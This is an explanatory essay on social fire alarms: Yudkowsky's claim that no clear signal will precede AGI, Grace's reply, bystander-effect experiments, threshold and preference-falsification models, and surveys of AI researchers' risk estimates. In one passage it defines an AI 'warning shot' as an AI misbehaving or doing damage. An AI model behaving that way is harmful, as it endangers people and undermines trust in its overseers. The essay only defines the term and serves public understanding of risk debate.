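# Social fire alarms: how visible signals change public concern about emerging technology risks

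## What is a social fire alarm?

A social fire alarm is a public signal that makes it socially safe to voice or act on a worry, regardless of how much it adds to the evidence of danger. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) took the idea from how people behave in burning buildings. Most debate about the idea still concerns AI, but it applies to any technology whose dangers are uncertain and whose critics risk looking foolish.

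Smoke seeping under an office door is fairly good evidence of fire, but people in a group may sit and watch it. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, people in a room filling with smoke reported it far less often when they had company. People who would ignore smoke will often leave when a fire alarm rings, even though the alarm may well be worse evidence, since alarms also ring for drills, burnt toast and faulty wiring. So evidence of fire can't be the only thing that moves them.

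### Yudkowsky's claim and Grace's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky based an argument on this puzzle in October 2017. He is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. He proposed that a fire alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. In his view, people had stayed in their seats because they were afraid of looking panicky, and they had mistaken that fear for doubt about the fire. He could not remember ever hearing an alarm that turned out to signal a real fire, but he had still walked out.

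He called the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks, but researchers disagree on a more exact definition. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions as inconsistent. People who disagree about what AGI is will find it hard to agree on what would show that it is close.

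Yudkowsky concluded that nothing short of AGI itself will serve as a fire alarm for AI, because every earlier sign will be open to dispute, and that anyone waiting for an agreed moment to act is waiting for something that will not come. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which announced the essay, quoted the choice he left readers with, which was to act despite the uncertainty or do nothing until it is too late to help much.

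The phrase has since taken on looser meanings. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, a page on AISafety.info, a reference site run by specialists and volunteers, credits Yudkowsky with coining it. The page distinguishes a fire alarm, a sign that AI has become very capable, which need not hurt anyone, from a "warning shot", which typically involves an AI misbehaving or doing damage. It adds that later writers have sometimes dropped the social psychology and used the term for any sign that AGI is near. *Warning shot*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, keeps the stricter meaning of a warning sign that creates common knowledge of an existential risk, but acknowledges that people sometimes use "fire alarm" for warning signs in general. The stricter meaning is the useful one here because the looser usage conflates whether an event shows that a danger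 is near with whether it lets people say so.

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but disputed his account of alarms, starting from the fact that people ignore them. She collected a month's worth of posts from people sitting through alarms in an airport, a hospital and their own flats. In the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals with the alarm sounding. Grace is not sure how far that reluctance explains the deaths. Ignored alarms are a particular problem for Yudkowsky's mechanism, which relies on common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. Common knowledge requires people to be certain that others think it acceptable to leave, and that those others are certain they think so too. Someone who hears an alarm and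 knows that people sometimes sit through them cannot be certain of the first, and can be even less certain of the second.

Grace guesses that fire alarms mostly alert people who have not noticed the fire, such as those asleep upstairs. In schools and dormitories, alarms are also backed by an authority that will make trouble for anyone who stays. They are unpleasant to listen to, and they give a cautious person evidence beyond her own sense of smell. Looking round the house for a fire seems reasonable after an alarm but slightly silly after "I think I smell smoke". All of these effects come in degrees, and none requires a single moment when everyone becomes free to act.

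Grace thinks that such moments are rare for any danger. Her examples are suggestive, though she admits they are quick sketches. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the hypothesis that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, and national bans seem to have followed, but a smaller group had already become worried and begun investigating before the report. Concern over recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, began with a few people troubled by some experiments and grew, despite opposition from other scientists, until the Asilomar conference on its hazards. In her account, evidence normally accumulates and people discuss it, with "brave people calling the problem early and eating the potential embarrassment".

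The two models compare as follows.

| Point of comparison | Yudkowsky | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| What holds people back | Fear that others will judge them for looking afraid, which they misread as uncertainty | Much the same pressure, which slows concern without stopping it |
| What happens as the technology advances | The feeling of uncertainty stays roughly constant until AGI | Evidence and discussion keep changing, and concern ratchets upward |
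| What would free people to act | An event that makes it common knowledge that acting is acceptable | Many smaller helps, such as evidence to cite, a person who goes first, or a rule from an authority |
| Whether it will come | Not before AGI | Much of it exists already, and people can build more |
| What a person should do | Act now, in spite of the uncertainty | Read the evidence as it comes, correct for the social pull toward nonchalance, and make it easier for others to speak |

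The table's description of Yudkowsky's view follows Grace's summary, and she says she may have misread him. She probably makes him sound more rigid than he was. He granted that the signs might become blatant shortly before the end, and he thought Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Elon Musk's tweeting about it, had already widened the range of what people could respectably say. Those events look much like Grace's smaller helps. Grace also says that Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because Hawking took responsibility for judging the danger. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players.

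Their remaining disagreement is partly about speed. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the copy of Grace's essay on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that she had shown alarms to be rare without showing that we can do without them. The commenter suggested that the world may handle risks badly because it so seldom has a way to create common knowledge, and cited the international response to COVID-19, the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, and global warming. The objection is fair, because Grace's cases show that concern can grow without an alarm but not that it grows in time. However, the commenter's examples do not show that a lack of common knowledge caused any of those failures. Grace herself says that the ordinary process does not look obviously up to the challenge, and she suspects that coordinated action on AI will come too late.

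### The basic concepts

Private concern is how worried a person is, whether or not anyone else knows it. Voiced concern is worry that a person expresses where others can see who is expressing it. A passenger who thinks the driver is going too fast but keeps quiet has only private concern. If she asks the driver to slow down in front of the other passengers, she voices her concern, though she may be just as frightened in both cases. One thing that can keep her quiet is what Grace calls fear shame, the expectation of being judged for looking afraid.

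Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If a manager tells ten employees separately that the firm is losing money, all ten know it, but none can tell whether the others do, so they may never discuss it. If she tells them together, each sees the others hear it. They learn nothing more about the firm's finances this way, but they do learn that they can talk about the losses with each other.

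Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most people privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. The standard everyday example is student drinking. In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published a set of surveys of Princeton undergraduates, three of which *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises. In two of them, 132 and 242 students rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they and the average student were with drinking on campus. The students rated themselves as less comfortable than they believed others to be. They could not all be right, because they were rating the group they belonged to. In the third survey, of 94 students, about a campus ban on beer kegs, the misperception was correlated with less action and a greater sense of alienation. The sample was small, and the correlation does not show whether misjudging their peers kept the students passive.

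A threshold warning is a single event or level that people have agreed on in advance, or all recognise, as the point at which to act. Many nurseries, for example, send a child home if her temperature is above a set figure. Nobody has to argue about it, and the member of staff who rings the parents does not look like a worrier. A partial signal is public evidence that raises concern somewhat without settling the matter. For example, a child might be flushed, off her food and unusually quiet. Each of these is a reason to watch her closely, and an experienced carer may be right to ring her parents because of them, but the carer will be relying on her own judgement and her colleagues may think she is fussing.

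### Partial signals about AI

Grace thought that AI already had plenty of partial signals by 2021, and her examples fall into three kinds. The first is the capability demonstration, in which people see or use a technology doing something new. Grace cited GPT-3, the text-writing model that OpenAI released in 2020, and "that freaking avocado chair", a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair, which OpenAI published to show off an image generator.

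Another example Grace gave was that AI can write code, though she cited no test score. Others can check and measure this capability, and once someone scores it on a standard test, it can yield a benchmark milestone, meaning a record score or a passing mark on that test.

Grace's remaining example was an expert risk survey she had helped run. Such surveys ask specialists how likely a technology is to cause grave harm. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), she and her colleagues reported that the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability to an outcome "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)" from high-level machine intelligence, their term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same researchers were hopeful on balance, giving median probabilities of 25% to a good outcome and 20% to an extremely good one. In conversation,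 Grace put the finding more bluntly, as a 5% chance that the technology "destroys the world or something equivalently bad".

In each case the speaker can point to something other than her own opinion. "Have you seen GPT-3 though?" is easier to say than "it seems to me that AI is scary", because a listener who scoffs has to scoff at GPT-3 as well. Social cover is a reason like this, which a person can cite so that others don't judge her for speaking. It doesn't need to be strong evidence. It also doesn't need to reach everyone at once, which is why Grace thinks partial signals can have much of the effect that Yudkowsky attributed only to a fire alarm.

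### Why a poll answer is not a public statement

The survey figures, including those from a larger 2023 poll, don't necessarily show that AI researchers are ready to speak up. In that poll, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One version of a separate question, about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, drew 1,321 answers with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The gap between the mean and the median implies that a minority gave much higher figures.

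But these researchers were answering a survey, so they did not have to raise the subject themselves, and colleagues who read the published medians and percentages cannot tell who gave which number. Two researchers could both answer 5% even if one brings up the risk at every lab meeting and the other is afraid to mention it to her supervisor. An estimate also doesn't show what the researcher thinks anyone should do. Another commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* made this point in response to Grace's claim that most machine-learning researchers agree that there is a serious risk. The commenter argued that putting the chance at 5% or more is not the same as agreeing that the risk is serious.

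What people believe, what they tell a pollster, and what they say or sign in front of others can therefore differ. People may voice either less or more concern in public than they feel in private. Grace observes that once a worried camp has formed, its members may win one another's approval by sounding alarmed, which could lead some people to exaggerate their concern.

Some people did speak under their own names in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic, publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, then wrote online that he put the chance of AI eliminating all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Many respondents to the 2023 survey had given figures of 10% or higher, though the question was broader and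 had no ten-year limit. Hubinger gave his figure where his employer and colleagues could read it, and we can't tell from the survey how many of the 38% would do the same.

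## Why do groups ignore danger signs that a lone person acts on?

### The smoke-filled room

Much of the argument about social fire alarms rests on one experiment with a few dozen students. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had male students fill in a questionnaire in a small room while white smoke came in through a wall vent. They gave the students six minutes to report it.

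Of the 24 students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors, who had instructions to stay calm and keep writing, and only one of the ten reported it. Another 24 students sat in eight groups of three, with no actors. Someone reported the smoke in only three of these groups, and only one of those reports came in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant.

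Comparing 75% of individuals with 38% of groups makes the effect look smaller than it was, because a group of three has three chances to produce a report. Suppose each member of a group had behaved as he would have done alone. Each would then have had a 25% chance of staying silent, and the chance of at least one report would have been

1 − 0.25³ = 1 − 0.016 ≈ 98%.

A group rate of 38% is what we would expect if three people each had an independent chance of about 15% of reporting. Being in a group therefore cut each student's chance of reporting from 75% to about 15%. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to luck, even with only eight groups. It is less certain that a group of three is less likely to report than one person alone, because reports from three more groups would have matched the lone students' rate.

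Grace is not troubled by the behavior of the students who sat with actors, because two people who look relaxed are some evidence that nothing is wrong, and it's normal to defer to others a little. The inaction of the groups without actors is harder to excuse, because nobody in them knew anything the others didn't. If each student took comfort from the other two, they were also taking comfort from him.

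People in groups were also slower to notice the smoke. Students on their own typically saw it in under five seconds, while the first person in a group to notice it took about 20. Latané and Darley thought this was because people look around freely when alone but keep their eyes on their work around others to avoid seeming to stare. But a 15-second delay can't explain why people in groups went several minutes without reporting the smoke.

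Afterwards, the students who had said nothing told the experimenters that they hadn't thought it was a fire. Many had decided it was steam or air-conditioning vapour. Several thought it was smog meant to simulate city life, and two students from different groups suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all of them claimed to have paid little or no attention to the others in the room.

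### Three explanations

One explanation is that people treat one another's calm as evidence. A student who can't tell smoke from steam glances at his neighbours, sees them writing, and concludes that it is steam. But they kept writing only because they had glanced at him and he looked calm. This is pluralistic ignorance, and it can happen without anyone feeling embarrassed. The student stays because he has convinced himself there is no danger, not because he is hiding his fear.

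A second explanation is that people fear looking foolish. On this account, the student suspects a fire but would rather put up with the smoke than panic and find out it was only steam. Grace's fear shame hypothesis extends this explanation to nearly every kind of risk.

The remaining explanation is that responsibility is spread across everyone present. The only witness to an emergency knows that any help must come from her and that any blame will fall on her. If there are four other witnesses, she can assume that one of them has already gone for help, so she may stay where she is even if she is very worried.

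How a social fire alarm can help depends on which of these is at work. If fear of looking foolish keeps people quiet, an anonymous poll would find private concern, and a signal could bring it into the open just by making it safe to speak. If people have taken comfort from one another's calm, the poll would find little concern, and they would need better evidence of the danger or the sight of someone else looking worried. If each person is leaving it to the others to act, making it safe to speak won't help much, and a particular person has to be made responsible.

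The students' own accounts favour the first explanation, since they said they had rejected the idea of a fire. Grace thinks this is weak evidence against fear shame. People who have ambiguous evidence and don't want to look scared may feel that they have simply judged there to be no fire. The smoke experiment can't settle the matter because the students could see one another, so either explanation could account for their behaviour.

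### What embarrassment cannot explain

The same two psychologists had already run an experiment in which bystanders could not see one another. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom about the problems of college life. One speaker said, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and said he was going to die. His microphone cut out after 125 seconds.

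All the voices except the student's own were recordings. Some students believed that only they could hear the victim, while others believed that one or four other people were also listening. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a student couldn't find out what the others were doing. The experimenter had said he would not be listening.

| People who could hear the seizure, as the student believed | Students tested | Reported it before the microphone went dead | Average time to report | Chance of at least one report, if all acted independently |
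|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| The student and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| The student and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses the formula from the smoke experiment, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of students who reported the seizure in time and *n* is the number of supposed listeners.

Darley and Latané concluded that the fall from 85% to 31% happened because responsibility had spread across the supposed listeners. Embarrassment in front of the others can't explain it, because none of them would have known who had left her room. The others' calm can't explain it either, because nobody could see or hear how they were reacting. Darley and Latané thought the students had also worried about making fools of themselves by overreacting and about spoiling the experiment, but a student who believed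 she was the only listener had the same worries. Embarrassment could make anyone hesitate, and the thought of other witnesses then made it easier to keep hesitating.

Students who never reported the seizure were concerned about it. When the experimenter came in to end the session, many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help.

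The table's last column shows that the victim's overall chance of getting help before his microphone went dead hardly depended on how many people were listening. Each person was less likely to act when there were more listeners, but the extra listeners made up for this. Help did come more slowly from larger groups. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a lone bystander and none from a group of five. In the smoke experiment, where people could watch one another, the extra people did not make up for each person being less likely to act, and groups reported the smoke about half as often as individuals. This suggests that seeing other people's calm faces discourages action more than knowing that they are there. The comparison is loose, though, because the smoke endangered the students themselves, the seizure endangered somebody else,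 and most of the students who heard the seizure were women.

Grace admits that it pains her to need two theories for two similar results. One alternative is that people leave a job to others out of calculation. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an online game in which more than 2,000 volunteers, in groups of two or five, played market traders earning $1 a day. When the market manager needed help, any trader who helped lost half a day's earnings, but if nobody did, every trader paid a $1 fine. Suppose that all the traders are selfish and cannot talk to each other. Each is indifferent between helping and not helping when there is a 50% chance that nobody else will help. In a group of two, each trader therefore helps 50% of the time, and the manager gets help 75% of the time. In a group of five, each helps only about 16% of the time, and the manager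 gets help about 58% of the time. So a larger group can do worse than a smaller one even if nobody in it is embarrassed or confused.

Another explanation starts with emotion. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) argue that the presence of others increases a bystander's personal distress, which triggers a reflex to avoid the situation or freeze, and that the strength of this reflex depends on her personality. This account fits the trembling hands well but the personality tests poorly, because Darley and Latané found that none of the tests predicted how quickly a student reported the seizure.

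### Grace's doubts about fear shame

Grace is quite sympathetic to the fear shame hypothesis, mostly because she recognises the feeling. During the pandemic, she found it embarrassing to wear a heavy-duty respirator when nobody around her had one, even if wearing it had no other downside. But she raises several objections to the hypothesis and has largely replaced it by the end of her essay.

Grace's first objection is that a difference between groups and individuals doesn't show which of them is wrong. A lone student with one doubtful piece of evidence may be right to look for more, while three people who all find the smoke doubtful may be right to stay put. People may also be too jumpy alone, and company may steady them. Latané and Darley considered something like this and rejected it, because company had changed how students interpreted the smoke, not how much danger they said they could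 tolerate. Grace is less sure, since a person who feels braver may also see less to fear. She adds that nobody in these experiments was in real danger. If the students half sensed that, their calm was partly correct, and groups in a real fire might behave differently.

She also doubts that people are hiding fear. To her, sitting in the smoke feels much like situations where looking scared isn't the problem, such as wearing a cape in public, correcting a professor's equation in front of a class, or leaving a room because hundred-dollar bills seem to be falling past the window. She borrows a friend's word, "groupstruck", for anyone hampered in any way by being watched. On this view, fear shame is one case of a wider reluctance to stand out.

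One of Grace's alternatives to fear shame is that leaving a group amounts to asking the others to follow. If they stay put, they have all seen you try to lead and fail. She suggests telling the two explanations apart by imagining that you say "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." If people are ashamed of fear, saying this should make leaving harder, because it admits to fear. If they dread a failed bid for leadership, it should make leaving easier, because it tells the others they needn't come. Grace's intuition is that it makes leaving easier. Her intuition isn't data, but the test is a good one, and an experimenter could run it by letting smoke into a room through a vent.

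Grace's last objection is that many groups express fear freely. People warn each other against panics, which would be odd if being in a group always made them calmer. Fears often become attached to a political side, as with climate change and COVID-19, and people who voice them then get approval from their own side and mockery only from people they already dislike. Grace thinks this may be a later stage of the same process. The first person to leave the building bears all the embarrassment, the second has company, and soon the people outside look down on those still inside. By then, people who join the worried group are conforming, and the smoke-filled room is no longer a good model of what holds people back.

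She ends up with a modest version of the hypothesis, in which the pressures against showing fear are somewhat stronger overall than the pressures to show it. That seems about right, and it is much weaker than the claim that fear shame suppresses caution everywhere.

### Later evidence

The finding that people help less when others are present has held up, but the average effect is smaller than the smoke experiment suggests. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. If half of lone bystanders help in some situation, an effect of that size would lower the share to a little over a third. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the other bystanders were real participants rather than actors told to do nothing.

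In an earlier experiment by Fischer, according to The Psychologist, participants saw a man begin to get violent with a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help, against 6% of those sitting with somebody else. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. One likely reason is that a serious threat is also clear, so people have less need to check each other's faces. This supports part of Grace's suspicion about experiments without real danger, and it suggests that the presence of others discourages helping most when nobody is sure whether there is an emergency.

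Direct replications of the smoke experiment are scarce. Grace discusses a filmed rerun in which participants sitting with actors stayed put despite both smoke and a sounding alarm. One later explained that she had been "looking for some sort of reaction from someone else". Dominic Abrams, the professor in the film, told Grace that it was a real experiment. He recalled also testing groups of three without actors, and said people were always slower when they had company. But his team never wrote up the work, and Grace rightly treats it as little more than an anecdote.

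Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. Darley and Latané opened their seizure paper with a badly inaccurate account of Kitty Genovese's murder in New York, in which 38 people watched without calling the police. According to *Experimental Research*, a textbook chapter from Thompson Rivers University, only six eyewitnesses testified at the trial, none of them had realised that the attack was lethal, and there are several reports of witnesses calling the police or going to help.

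Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I be helped?*, studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. In about nine out of ten, at least one bystander did something to help. Each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%, according to The Loh Down on Science's *Help Needed*. Odds of 9 to 1 would become 9.9 to 1, raising the chance of help only from 90% to just under 91%.

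These findings are more compatible with the experiments than they seem. Philpot and colleagues measured whether anybody helped, whereas the experiments mostly measured whether a given person did. If ten onlookers each have only a 20% chance of stepping in, and they act independently, somebody will step in 89% of the time. The footage therefore can't show whether each bystander would have been more likely to act if alone. It also came from areas full of bars and nightclubs, where some bystanders may have been drinking, according to PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10*. And a street fight is easier to recognize than smoke from a vent, which could be mistaken for steam.

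### From a waiting room to a public debate

That last difference is a reason to take the smoke experiment seriously as a model for emerging technologies, whose dangers are usually much more like smoke from a vent than a fight outside a bar. Specialists disagree about what the signs mean, and an outsider deciding how worried to be will naturally look at how worried the specialists seem. If the specialists are also judging the danger by each other's reactions, their calm is weaker evidence than she thinks.

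Diffusion of responsibility should also affect how people respond to technology risks. A member of the public can assume that regulators are watching a technology, and a researcher can assume that a colleague with more standing would have spoken up by now. In the seizure experiment, students who had reported the seizure were obviously relieved and accepted the experimenter's assurance that everything was under control.

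People have more time to respond to a technology risk than to smoke in a waiting room, and this probably helps. In a waiting room, they must react within minutes, in front of whoever happens to be there. Over several years, a worried person can start with one listener she trusts and go on to a larger group if that goes well. Grace gives two examples from her own life. At about three one morning, her boyfriend asked whether she could smell smoke too, and she told him she had already checked the house. Another time, she and some colleagues heard a very loud bang in a foreign city. The group joked about it and changed the subject, while she stayed worried and discreetly looked it up on her phone. She thinks the jokes were a way of testing whether others were concerned, and that a serious reply could have led the group to discuss the bang seriously. Extra time only helps if people use it to sound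 each other out. In the seizure experiment, where participants could not confer, nobody who stayed silent for the first three minutes after the fit ever reported it.

In other ways, a long debate is harder on the person who speaks up. A student who mistakes steam for smoke feels silly for a minute in front of people he may never see again, but a scientist who warns of a danger twenty years off may look wrong for most of that time to the people who decide on her grants and promotions. None of these experiments tested this, so we can't use them to estimate how large the effect is.

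The biggest difference is what counts as success. In the waiting-room and intercom experiments, one report was enough because an experimenter was there to deal with it. A large field will almost always produce at least one report. If 10,000 researchers each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of speaking out, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be less than one in 20,000. But on average only ten would speak, and the other 9,990 could easily dismiss them as cranks. There is seldom anyone whose job is to deal with a public warning, so its effect depends on how many of the other researchers join in after the first ten speak.

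## How does one person speaking up affect the next?

A person's participation threshold is the number of people who must already have spoken up before she will. If ten people have spoken, someone else will join them only if her threshold is ten or lower. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) uses thresholds to explain riots, strikes and the spread of new habits, and the same reasoning applies to a profession that keeps quiet about a danger.

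### Two nearly identical crowds

Granovetter's model is for choices with two options, where the advantages and disadvantages of each depend partly on how many others have taken it. For example, a rioter in a large crowd is less likely to be arrested than one on his own. As a crowd grows, most people therefore reach a point where joining looks better than staying out, and that point is their threshold. Someone who will break a window alone has a threshold of 0, and Granovetter calls him an instigator. A respectable citizen with a lot to lose might join only after 80 or 90 people out of 100 have.

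A threshold describes a person's behavior rather than her beliefs. A researcher who is very frightened of a technology but also afraid of her head of department may have the same threshold as a mildly worried colleague with tenure.

Granovetter describes a crowd of 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by another with threshold 2, the instigator still breaks a window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters, so nobody joins him. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and "a demented troublemaker" in the second, although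 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the group that has joined by step *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. If 60% have joined, the people taking part at the next step are exactly those with thresholds of 60% or less, so

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because nobody still outside has seen enough people join.

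Sudden jumps can also happen in a crowd with an ordinary mix of thresholds. Granovetter modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve, keeping the average at 25 while varying the standard deviation. As the standard deviation rose to about 12, the final number of rioters increased gradually to about six. Just beyond 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100. A wider spread puts more people near zero, and at some point there are enough of them to bring in the large group in the middle. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from the average level of interest to its distribution. In a worried profession, a survey that reports only average concern could therefore miss what determines whether anyone speaks up.

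Who has already joined matters too. Granovetter describes a man who will join a riot once 50% of the crowd is rioting. If 48 of 100 people are rioting and he knows no one in the crowd, he stays out. But if he knows 20 of the 100, 15 of those friends are rioting, and each friend counts double with him, he sees the equivalent of 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

Chance also matters. Suppose every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common in a city, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of these crowds will have no instigator, and another 14% will have one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So at most one person riots in about half the crowds, even though the city as a whole has the thresholds for a full riot. Similarly, the staff of two laboratories could be equally worried, but only one group might write an open letter.

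### Ten engineers

Suppose ten engineers privately worry about a product their company is building, and have the thresholds in the first row below. Each needs at least one colleague to speak up first, so nobody does.

| What changes | Thresholds | Average | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | Nobody |
| One engineer's threshold falls from 1 to 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | All ten |
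| Instead, the five highest fall by 1 each | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4.1 | Nobody |
| Instead, a weak signal lowers every threshold by ½ | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 | 4.1 | Nobody |
| A second weak signal lowers them by another ½ | 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3.6 | All ten |

Reassuring the five most reluctant engineers shifts the group's average willingness to speak up five times as much as reassuring one of the most willing, but it would have no visible effect until someone else spoke up.

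The first weak signal also seems to have no effect, because an engineer who needs half a colleague to speak first must still wait for one. After the second signal, two engineers will speak unprompted. The others then join two at a time until all ten have spoken. The two signals are equally strong and neither would have worked alone, though an observer would credit only the second.

A signal with no visible effect may therefore still have lowered the engineers' thresholds, or it may have done nothing, and an outside observer couldn't tell which. Someone would have to ask the engineers in confidence, before and after the signal, how many colleagues they would want to see speak up before doing so themselves. The example also assumes that the signals' effects add up and last. If the engineers have stopped thinking about the first signal by the time the second arrives, their thresholds may have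 risen again.

The silence in the first row is also fragile, because if any one of the ten speaks for an unrelated reason, such as a quarrel with a manager, the other nine follow. Suppose each engineer has a 1% chance of doing this in any month. The chance that at least one does within a year is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. In a debate that lasts for years, thresholds may affect when people speak more than whether they ever do.

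This makes the dispute between Yudkowsky and Grace harder to settle by observing how people behave. The engineers gradually become more willing to speak, as Grace would expect, but their behaviour changes suddenly, as it would after a fire alarm.

### Preference falsification

Granovetter takes thresholds as given, but *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) derives them from a conflict between reputation and conscience. A person's private preference is the position she would take in a secret ballot, and her public preference is the one she conveys to other people. Preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. For example, a researcher who worries about a technology but tells a journalist that the fears are overblown is falsifying her preference. In Kuran's model nobody can stay neutral, so everyone publicly sides with either the government or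 the opposition.

People in the model care about the approval they get for their public position, and they get more of it when more people share that position. They also dislike compromising their integrity, and they dislike it more the further their public position is from their private one. They ignore the benefits of changing the government, because one person's support will hardly affect the outcome. Everyone would enjoy a better government whether or not they had risked anything for it, so it is puzzling that anyone takes the risk. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) traces this "paradox of revolution" to work by Mancur Olson and Gordon Tullock.

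A simple version with made-up numbers shows how the model works. Let *x* be how worried a researcher privately is, from 0 to 1, and let *S* be the share of her colleagues she expects to speak out. Suppose that the approval she gets is worth *S* if she speaks and 1 − *S* if she does not, and that integrity is worth 0.8*x* if she speaks and 0.8(1 − *x*) if she does not. She will speak when

*S* + 0.8*x* > (1 − *S*) + 0.8(1 − *x*), which simplifies to *S* > 0.9 − 0.8*x*.

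If she is half convinced of the danger (*x* = 0.5), she waits until she expects more than half her colleagues to speak. If she is completely convinced (*x* = 1), she still waits until she expects more than 10% of them to speak.

Suppose everyone in the field is completely convinced of the danger. If they all expect silence, nobody speaks, and their expectation proves correct. If they all expect 11% to speak, everybody speaks, though that shared expectation would take something close to common knowledge. Private concern is already at its maximum in both cases, so more evidence of danger could not end the silence.

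Kuran reaches a similar conclusion about revolutions. Growing discontent can create the conditions for one but can't start it, because the discontented still have reason to wait for each other. A revolution starts when there is a change in how much support people expect the opposition to have, or in how well each side can reward its supporters. He cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between collective violence and mass discontent. But his conclusion depends on assuming that nobody outside the opposition's leadership cares enough about integrity to speak alone. A few people with thresholds of 0 would change that conclusion, and most professions probably have some.

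Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise almost everybody yet seem inevitable afterward. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, leading the opposition from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience that older men like him would not live to see Russia's revolution, which began within weeks.

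These people were judging by what others showed in public, and discontented Iranians and Russians had good reason to show little. Once the opposition looked strong, they had much less reason to hide their discontent. Hidden grievances came into the open, and historians could use them to build almost any explanation they liked. Kuran adds that once later events have revealed a trend, people tend to project it back into the past and so overestimate what anyone could have known.

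People also falsify their preferences after a cascade, but in the other direction. Many of the Shah's supporters joined Khomeini's side as his victory began to look likely, so that side came to include people who privately preferred the Shah. If concern about a technology became the respectable view among researchers, some would sign an open letter without being very worried.

### What onlookers learn from a crowd

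In these models, when others speak up, it mainly makes speaking safer or more rewarding for the next person. It can also teach onlookers about the danger itself. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. They came in five cycles, and she argued that they made public some of the hidden information about how bad the regime was.

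In her account, citizens know something about the regime from their own lives but can't tell how typical their experiences are. Protesting is a burden, so people who turn out show that their experiences were bad enough to make it worthwhile. Onlookers compare the number who came with the number they had expected. They discount people who protest at every opportunity, since those people would have come anyway. Moderates are more informative, because they would have stayed home if things had been tolerable.

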